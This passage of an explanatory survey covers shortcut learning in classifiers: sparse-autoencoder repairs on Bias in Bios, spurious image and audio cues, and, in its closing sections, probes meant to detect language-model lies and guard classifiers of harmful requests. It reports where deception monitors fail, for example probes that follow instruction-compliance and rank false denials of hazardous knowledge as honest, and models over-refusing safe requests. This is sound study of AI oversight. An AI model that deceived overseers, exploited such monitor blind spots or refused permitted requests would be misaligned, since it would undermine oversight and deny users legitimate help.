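The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are only partly reassuring. On planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the false successes visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that stayed within range. All the interventions were also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems. The results therefore don't show how often a search inside an MLP would mislead.

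### Controls for an internal test

The easiest control is to repeat the whole search on the same network with random weights. If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is about as high as in the trained network, the score is weak evidence of what training produced. For a direction found inside one MLP, it is more informative to randomise only that MLP, as Makelov and colleagues did. A low score on a random network is only a first step, because it can't show whether the trained network has dormant pathways of its own.

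Researchers should also choose the class of maps before they see the results, and fit rival causal models with the same maps and the same amount of training. In the "not" example, they should fit the shortcut model as carefully as the intended one. If a flexible map gives both models a high score, the test does not distinguish them. If rotations give only one a high score, that is better evidence for that model, although the other's low score could mean that the network stores its variable nonlinearly.

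The inputs for the final test should differ from those used to fit the map in ways that matter for the task. For "not", that means new nouns as well as new sentences. Another useful check is to leave one kind of sentence pair out of the fitting and then give it to the network as an ordinary input. If swaps produce "entailment" for "not" with the more general word in the premise, but the network answers "neutral" to real pairs of that kind, the swaps have created a behaviour that the network doesn't otherwise have.

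To check whether an intervention has put the classifier in an unnatural state, an auditor can compare a partial swap with a swap of all the activations at the same location, and can clamp later activations to their natural range. If the partial and full swaps disagree, the partial swap may be misleading, but the disagreement doesn't prove it, because opposing signals may cancel out in the full swap. Clamping also needs a control, in which the auditor plants a pathway in a copy of the classifier and sees whether the check catches it. Liu and Chen's threshold missed at least 97% of planted pathways that were spread over many neurons and kept each neuron within its normal range.

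## Can unwanted features be found and removed without naming them first?

Swapping, erasing and flipping all test a cue that somebody already suspects. Most tests also need examples in which the proxy appears without the intended concept, or the reverse. An auditor may have neither a suspected cue nor such examples. In the early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an X-ray always matched its label, so there were no exceptions on which to measure worst-group accuracy and no balanced sample for refitting the last layer. LEACE would not help either, even with the source of each image labelled, because the average difference between the sources is also the average difference between sick and healthy patients, and LEACE would remove both.

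UNMASK looks for text cues that no one has named beforehand, but only those that a line of code can detect. Another approach is to split the network's representations into many small features, inspect those that affect the output, and switch off the ones that are unrelated to the task.

### Splitting a representation into features

A sparse autoencoder can do the splitting. It writes a representation *r* as a sum of directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

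$$r = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(r)\, v_i + \varepsilon(r), \qquad f(r) = \max(0,\ Wr + c)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction *vᵢ* of length 1, and *fᵢ*(*r*) is how active the feature is for this input. *b* is a constant, and the error *ε*(*r*) is the part of *r* that the dictionary fails to reproduce. *M* is much larger than the number of activations in *r*. Training adjusts the directions, the weights *W* and the constants *b* and *c* to make ‖*ε*‖² + *λ*∑*fᵢ* small. The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one input. After training, a person works out what a feature responds to, mostly by reading the texts that activate it.

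An experimenter switches off a feature by subtracting *fᵢ*(*r*)*vᵢ* from the representation and leaving the rest, including the error, unchanged. If the grocer's network had one feature for redness and another for tray colour, she could switch off the tray-colour feature without labelling any trays.

### Professors, nurses and gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turn this into a way to repair classifiers, which they call SHIFT:

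1. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's error on its training data would grow if the feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect.
2. Have a person judge whether each of these features is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same data with those features still off.

The test of SHIFT used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender alone was enough to identify each person's profession. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

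The autoencoders for Pythia-70M have about 600,000 features, and 67 had a large enough effect to pass the first step. That step can't separate proxy from concept, because a gender feature and a nursing feature are equally helpful on this training set, so a person has to judge which is which. Marks and colleagues read the passages from general web text that activated each feature most, along with the words whose probability changed most when the feature was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

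| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

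The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A perfect profession classifier would score 50% in this column. Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns imply that the original classifier was right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. It therefore relied mostly on gender, and SHIFT removed most of that dependence without using any biographies from these last two groups.

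Marks and colleagues also meant to run SHIFT with individual neurons, but could make sense of almost none of them. They gave the neurons an advantage instead, using gender labels to choose the 55 with the most influence on gender accuracy, and the result was still much worse. In a separate test, raters gave the features that mattered most to this classifier an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. (Neurons may be more useful in image networks. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that these partly separate spurious features across neurons, to a degree that varies with the network's design.)

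Choosing features with gender labels was supposed to be an upper bound on what a person could achieve. It matched SHIFT on profession but did worse on the worst group, probably because it selected features for their effect on gender accuracy and not for the good of the weakest group. (The 62.9% can't be exactly right if the groups were equal, because the other two figures imply at least 68% for every group.)

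The concept bottleneck is a simpler alternative. It describes each biography by its similarity to 20 words that a person has chosen, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. Like SHIFT, it requires someone to know the intended concept but not the proxy.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment only partly supports this. They chose the data because gender predicted the label, and they also judged which features were unwanted, so the experiment didn't test whether a reviewer unaware of the cue would discover it.

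### Larger models and a cheaper search

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which doesn't estimate effects inside the classifier. Instead, it averages one layer's autoencoder features over each biography and fits a linear classifier to the averages, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with large weights and switches off those related to gender.

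| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 50.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
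| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |

Most of SHIFT's improvement came from switching features off on Pythia-70M, but from retraining on the Gemma models. Before retraining, the 2B classifier's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time, yet it was wrong on more than half of its worst group. A gender score near 50% is therefore weak evidence of a good repair, because a classifier that answered "nurse" to every biography would score exactly 50%. The 2B classifier's figures suggest that it also gave one profession far too often. Switching off dozens of features may have shifted all its scores in one direction, which retraining would correct.

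The concept bottleneck did much better on the Gemma models than on Pythia-70M. On the 9B model, its worst-group accuracy matched that of either method with retraining. When the intended concept is as easy to describe as a profession, 20 well-chosen words may do about as well as a dictionary of features.

CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M and 107.4 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 257.6 and 908.4 for SHIFT. These times leave out the human inspection, which is probably the slowest part of both methods. Yin and colleagues list between 41 and 71 selected features for each combination of method and model. (For SHIFT on Pythia-70M they list 49, where Marks and colleagues switched off 55, although the accuracies are identical.)

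SHIFT estimates how removing a feature affects an existing classifier, while CircuitLasso trains a new classifier on the features and ranks them by its weights. A large weight for a gender feature therefore doesn't show that the original classifier used it. The reviewers in this experiment also looked specifically for features connected with gender, so they had chosen the unwanted concept in advance.

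### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT for a different purpose, to compare autoencoders with one another. A better dictionary should make it possible to remove the proxy more cleanly. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that switching features off achieves:

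$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Each *A* is an accuracy on balanced data, and *A*<sub>balanced</sub> is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The Pythia-70M figures from Marks and colleagues, without retraining, would give an *S* of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaces the person. It is given the five passages that activate a feature most and the five words that the feature promotes most, and it rates the feature's connection to each concept from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions where the model's ratings differed from theirs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This agreement is moderate, and the figures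 may be too high if they were measured on the examples used for the adjustments. The model also tended to give a 0 to features that did have a connection. If it does this for a feature connected to nursing, SHIFT may delete something the task needs.

These errors matter less for ranking autoencoders. Scores with and without the model's filter were strongly correlated (0.81), and Karvonen and colleagues found that a faster version without a judge was a good substitute. But that version selects features with a probe for the proxy, so someone must label the proxy first. They also propose a score for datasets with no planted proxy. It switches off the features most relevant to one class and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while probes for the other classes don't.

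People also misjudge features. The raters in the study by Marks and colleagues were machine-learning researchers, and they often described a feature by its topic and overlooked its grammatical role. Some features may have no single correct description. For example, one that responded to "her patients" could count as a gender feature or a nursing feature.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A reviewer can judge only the features in the dictionary. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model's activations, and SHIFT leaves this error in place. A proxy could survive in the error, or across many features that each have too small an effect for anyone to review.

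In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested what happens when features are missing. They cut the Pythia-70M dictionaries from 32,768 features to 4,096 and ran SHIFT on Bias in Bios, using gender labels instead of human judgement to choose the features. Worst-group accuracy reached only 48.6%, and the classifier's answers still matched gender 68.2% of the time. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 57.1%, but the answers still matched gender 68.8% of the time. If the dictionary can't express part of a proxy, retraining on data where the proxy always works doesn't teach the classifier to ignore that part.

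They then trained the small dictionaries further on text that resembled five sample biographies. Worst-group accuracy rose to 78.8%, and to 88.5% with retraining, so fitting a dictionary to the subject can matter more than making it large. The full-size dictionary also improved, from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining but only from 89.0% to 89.5% after it. The 76.0% may not be a fair baseline, because it matches the figure Marks and colleagues got from human judgement.

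General dictionaries miss rare concepts in particular. Muhamed and colleagues cite a very large dictionary that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for its coffee shops or street intersections. A general dictionary could likewise lack a feature for a rare mark on a hospital's forms.

The missing part isn't always important. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Removing a few features destroyed its performance, even with all the errors left in place, so the errors evidently held no copy of the removed information that the model could use. But this has to be shown for each task.

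### Unsuspected cues in photographs

People reviewed internal features at scale before sparse autoencoders became common. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used an image network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, which makes its features easier to visualise. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they took the five last-layer features that contributed most to the category's score. Reviewers looked at the images that activated each feature most, along with heat maps and copies of the images altered to strengthen the feature, and decided whether the feature represented the object itself or something else.

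Of the 5,000 pairs of category and feature, they judged 630 spurious, spread over 357 categories. These included rippling water for otters and human hands for rhinoceros beetles. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the category, so the same flower feature is part of the object for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

An auditor can also use the features to rank pictures by how strongly the spurious cues appear, and so find exceptions for further tests, such as otters on land. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of 89 networks at the two ends of this ranking, and all of them did worse overall where the cues were weak. This is broader evidence than finding a cue in one network, though pictures of otters on land may also be harder for other reasons.

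The method also found a proxy that nobody had been looking for. Researchers had long used CelebA's hair-colour labels to study gender as a proxy for hair colour. Wang and colleagues found features that responded to faces instead of hair, and the pictures that activated them most showed people of the same race. They infer that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin.

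### Laughter in the applause

An auditor who can't look inside a classifier can collect explanations of its answers and search them for recurring themes. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried this on classifiers they had trained on clips in which one kind of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. To explain an answer, they silenced short stretches of the clip and noted which ones mattered. Six audio-language models described the most important tenth of each clip, and a language model condensed the descriptions for 30 clips into a few concepts. A concept counted if at least three of the six models supported it.

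The scores in the table average the accuracy on the target sound and on all other sounds.

| Target sound | Planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Concept related to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car | male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
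| Dog | clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse without the planted cue, and the procedure clearly identified the cue in three of those four. It correctly reported nothing about clocks for the fifth. Wind is harder to isolate because it blows while the bird sings, so silencing part of the clip removes both.

Some of the concepts were misleading. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the list included "Explosion", apparently a misdescription of the clapping, and "Beep", which had more support than "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues traced the beeps to background music that the procedure had cut into short pieces. An auditor who didn't already know the answers would have had to investigate both concepts.

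### Searching and repairing with few exceptions

Another method, SpRAy, clusters the heat maps of many pictures by similarity, in the hope that each cluster reflects a different rule. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested whether SpRAy could identify which pictures contain a proxy. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 pictures, with as few as ten in each minority group.

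SpRAy was almost perfect when the proxy was the brightness of a plain background. When the proxy was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the pictures in one of its groups belonged there. For four of the nine datasets, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for both classes, even after extensive tuning by people who knew the answer. SpRAy sometimes grouped tissue samples by a black bar covering part of the image, and celebrity photographs by background colour. The bar and the background colour may be real proxies that nobody planted, but Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifiers used them.

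They also compared five ways to repair the classifiers. Four require knowing which pictures contain the proxy. These are refitting the last layer, minimising the error of the worst group, projecting out a concept vector, and penalising sensitivity to that vector. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its old label. As in SHIFT, the teacher has to recognise only the intended concept.

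The table gives worst-group accuracy. The fourth column shows whichever of the four methods did best on that dataset, using the true proxy labels.

| Task | Proxy | Before repair | Best of four with proxy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | background brightness | 1.8% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | watermark opacity | 7.3% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair | gender | 38.2% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
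| Cancer in tissue | hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

CFKD did well for a method without proxy labels, but it isn't reliable. On a second version of the cancer data, in which the tint was informative for only one of the two classes, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor wouldn't have, and a human expert acting as the teacher instead would have to check several thousand altered pictures.

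Choosing a method was also difficult, because the validation data that Delzer and Bender used to select settings often had only two pictures per minority group. On the smiling task, minimising the worst group's error gave 40.8% accuracy on that group with SpRAy's poor labels, but only 4.8% with the true labels. Better labels should not make a repair so much worse, so the difference probably reflects luck in the selection.

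### When the repair looks complete

After retraining, SHIFT's classifier on Pythia-70M was as accurate as one trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that little of the gender shortcut remained, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The test set and the comparison classifier's training data were balanced only for gender, so both classifiers could rely on another cue associated with being a professor, such as the length of the biography, and still get similar scores.

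The grocer could make the same mistake. Suppose she photographed most of her ripe tomatoes in the afternoon, so they have longer shadows as well as blue trays. She finds the tray feature, switches it off, and tests the network on new photographs with trays assigned at random. If she again photographs the ripe tomatoes in the afternoon, accuracy may rise to 95% even though the network relies on the shadows.

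She could rank the repaired network's features again, since a proxy that had little effect compared with the tray may now have a large one. She should also test the network on photographs that someone else took in another shop and at other times of day.

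## Do lie detectors and safety classifiers track what they are named for?

Tests in new settings have exposed shortcuts in two kinds of classifier that developers use to monitor language models. A lie detector labels a model's answer as honest or deceptive. A safety classifier, often called a guard, labels a user's request as safe or harmful before the model answers it. Deception and harm are both hard to judge from the words alone, because a false statement can be a joke and a question about poison can come from a nurse.

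### Training a probe to detect lies

Many lie detectors are linear probes on the language model's representations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Take a true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
2. Insert it as the model's answer in two conversations. In one, the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. In the other, it tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive one.
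3. Record one layer's activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer except the last five.
4. Train a probe to predict from these activations which system prompt the conversation had.

Without the last five tokens, the probe gets "The blue whale is the..." but not the ending, so it can't learn from whether the statement is true. The probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive. In the original tests, which included a model concealing insider trading, such probes had AUROCs above 0.96.

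But the model never lies in these training examples. Both classes contain the same words, and only the instructions differ, so the probe can learn to detect anything the instructions change. For example, a true statement is consistent with the honest prompt but violates the deceptive one. If the model's activations already contain information about how the statement will end, a probe that detects violated instructions would predict the labels as well as one that detects deception.

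Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. The result is equally consistent with the probes having learned something about the wording of the prompts, since the two classes differ only in their prompts.

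### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

A model playing a character can output false statements while following its instructions, so role-play is a useful test of lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts. Five are real-world types (such as a flat-earther), five come from fiction (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five come from history (such as a medieval physician). The prompts describe the character but contain no instructions on how to answer.

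Three language models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as "a helpful assistant", which gave 8,916 answers. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had obviously faked it. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character.

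They then tested eight earlier probe designs, one of them in two versions. When each answer followed its own system prompt, most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that setup every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe that recognised only the prompt would score perfectly. The early COVID-19 datasets had the same flaw.

To remove this cue, they placed both answers under the character's prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers as more honest than false ones. The last three columns show further tests that set truth against another cue.

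| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
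| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
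| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 with separate prompts to 0.328 with a shared one, so it ranked the false answer as more honest about two times in three. Even the probes that scored highest with separate prompts fell sharply. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored highest with separate prompts and fell from 1.000 to 0.171. On Gemma 3, the best probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

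The model wrote the true answers under a different prompt, so they are out of place under the character's prompt, but this can't by itself explain the failures. von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers under the assistant's prompt, where the false ones are out of place. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better there than under the character's prompt, and "Did you lie?" reached 0.991.

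### Truth against three other cues

Under a character's prompt, the true answer is unlikely, disagrees with the character's beliefs and goes against the instruction to play the part. A probe might be following any of these cues, so von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that gives points only for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, the model is more likely to give the wrong answer to the next question than the right one.
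- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief but breaks no instruction.
- **Compliance.** The system prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the format, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket gives nothing away.

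A probe that followed only the competing cue would score 0. On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance, seven of them below 0.2. The exception, which uses the question "Are you being deceptive?", still ranked most answers the wrong way round under separate prompts and all of them on the persona-belief test.

The training data could explain the result for the probe trained on statements in a chat. The user asks the model to state a fact, so a false statement also fails to do what the user asked. But the version trained outside a chat had no requests in its training data, and it scored even lower, so the link may come from the language model itself. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models' representations of dishonesty and of breaking rules may overlap because developers train models to be honest.

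Natarajan and colleagues had a model play a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to leave out or play down information. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

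The three tests are less precise than their scores make them look. Each test repeats one template, so results on its examples tend to be correlated, and scores near 0 or 1 are easy to get. The probe trained on statements in a chat scored 0.000 on persona belief in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. On compliance, only four of the nine probes scored below chance in Gemma 4. The likelihood test also includes the correct answer in the prompt, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the model repeats it.

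### Training against the cues

von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe. They started with true and false statements in a chat, both plain and negated, and added questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. "No" obeys the instruction and gets more than 99% of the model's probability, so in these examples a probe can't succeed by following compliance or likelihood.

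The new probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with a shared one. Its perfect scores on the three tests are weaker evidence because, as its makers acknowledge, the training was designed to remove those cues. The character test is more convincing, since the training data contained no characters. Without the added questions, a similar probe scored 0.885 with a shared prompt and 0.105 on compliance.

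Its averages also stayed at 0.900 or above on the two Gemma models, but fictional characters were harder. For the Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3, the score with a shared prompt was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real one.

They warn that other confounding cues probably remain. Their best evidence is the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4, which scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 with a shared prompt, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the failure. They also tested only single questions, whereas a model may drift into a character over a long conversation.

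### When is a false answer a lie?

Not all researchers count every false answer given in character as a lie. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) labelled a set of answers honest because the model wasn't trying to fool anyone, then tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on them. One probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, the other on role-play.

The role-play probe and the instruction probe both flagged 87% to 100% of answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36% when it translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, so the topic of deception alone wasn't enough to produce the high rates. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of answers and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

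The rate was also below 36% when the model played an alien visiting Earth, but in the printed example the alien answers that Russia is the largest country, which is true. Some of the alien's answers may have contained no falsehood for a probe to detect.

The medieval peasant shows the disagreement most clearly. Gupta and colleagues would count a flag on his false beliefs as a false alarm, while von Klinski and colleagues would count a missed falsehood by their medieval physician as a failure. At least three properties can come apart:

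| Answer | False | Contradicts what the model says by default | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented excuse to a manager | yes | yes | yes |
| A reply in "wrong answers only" | yes | yes | no |
| An honest mistake | yes | no | no |
| A true detail chosen to hide a fault | no | no | yes |

A perfect detector for any one of these columns would make errors on the others. von Klinski and colleagues chose the second column for safety reasons, because a user sees the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. This makes sense for a medical app set up to play a medieval physician, if the patient can't see the system prompt, but less sense when the user asked for wrong answers.

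Whether a statement is deceptive depends partly on what the listener knows. Gupta and colleagues recommend defining deception by something observable, such as outputs that systematically make an evaluator less accurate. A sarcastic reply would then count as deceptive only if it misled the evaluator. This definition can settle how to label the test data, but a probe may have no access to what the listener believes.

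### One detector or several?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are several kinds of deception and that detecting them takes several probes. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, trained a probe on each pair, and tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe's average AUROC was 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797.

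The last figure overestimates what an auditor could achieve, because the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. Two checks suggest that the gain isn't all luck. The best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On newly generated examples of each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types by chance.

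However, the 16 types don't each need a separate probe, because the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave closely correlated scores. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly rely on the same general signal of deceptive intent.

Some kinds of lie reverse a probe's ranking. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five kinds of probe on plain fabrications, then tested them on answers in which a model, asked whether it knew how to do something hazardous, either admitted that it did or falsely denied it. The AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19, so the probes usually ranked false denials as more honest than admissions. A probe trained on part of this dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95, so those activations did contain information that distinguishes the two.

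Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial in opposite ways. A simpler explanation would be that the probe follows the compliance cue. Safety training discourages models from sharing hazardous knowledge, so here the lie is the compliant answer. A probe that followed compliance would produce the same inverted ranking, though nobody has tested this on these data. The effect also varies between models. The same kinds of probe, trained on a wider mix of lies, scored between 0.35 and 0.54 in Gemma 2 27B.

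Adding more kinds of lie to the training data is not an easy fix. Moustafa and colleagues compared training with fabrications, exaggerations, omissions, a mixture of all three, or none of them, and the mixture never performed best. Von Klinski and colleagues show with their new probe that a single probe can cover many characters once its training data break the link with compliance. But they tested it only on direct false answers, so it may still miss concealment and misleading truths.

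A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies lying, whether or not the model uses that signal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines whether models use such signals when told to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally.

### Innocent requests with violent words

The most obvious proxy that a classifier of harmful requests could use is vocabulary. Words such as "kill" and "bomb" are common in dangerous requests, but people also ask how to kill a process on a computer. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this problem with safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. It tests chat models directly, and a refusal counts as the label "harmful".

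Several leading models of the time refused safe requests. *XSTest* attributes this to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to certain words and phrases. One version of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, while another declined, calling such questions "not meaningful". Changing the system prompt affected the refusals, but not consistently.

As with HANS, errors don't prove that the model uses the suspected shortcut, because a model that refused anything unusual would fail too. Pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in what the user wants would provide stronger evidence.

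*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, uses such pairs for training. The company divided its written safety rules into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful one, it wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and, where possible, the same sensitive words. A request for help with arson might mention accelerants and ignition points, and so might a question about how investigators analyse a fire. If "accelerant" is equally common in the harmful and harmless examples, a classifier can't predict the label from that word alone.

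The training and test data contain 1,259,451 requests. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary. Both requests in a pair are kept in the same set, so the classifier is never tested on a request after being trained on its counterpart.

The pairs may introduce new proxies, as Kaushik and colleagues' edits did. Each harmless counterpart takes one of nine fixed angles, including law, history, journalism and medicine. A classifier could learn to recognise these angles rather than intent. The company reduces this risk by also giving harmful requests educational and research pretexts.

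On seven public benchmarks, the smaller of two classifiers wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier open model. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flagged requests that are harmful and the percentage of harmful requests that are flagged.) The models differ in many ways besides the pairs, so this comparison can't show how much the pairs helped.

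Contrast consistency on new pairs would be a more direct measure, because a classifier that relies only on the shared sensitive words would never get both items in a pair right.

### When the language becomes the cue

An early version of the classifier learned another proxy for harm, non-English text. The company had translated only harmful requests into other languages, and the classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The company responded by translating both the harmful and the safe request in each pair into 46 languages. The table shows how often the smaller classifier flagged safe requests after this change.

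| Language group | Safe requests flagged |
|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 16.2% |
| English | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% |

These figures probably come from PolyGuardPrompts, because a simple average over its languages reproduces the reported overall rate of 23.9%. If so, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai. The test consists largely of the same requests translated into 17 languages, so the differences are good evidence that the language affects the decision.

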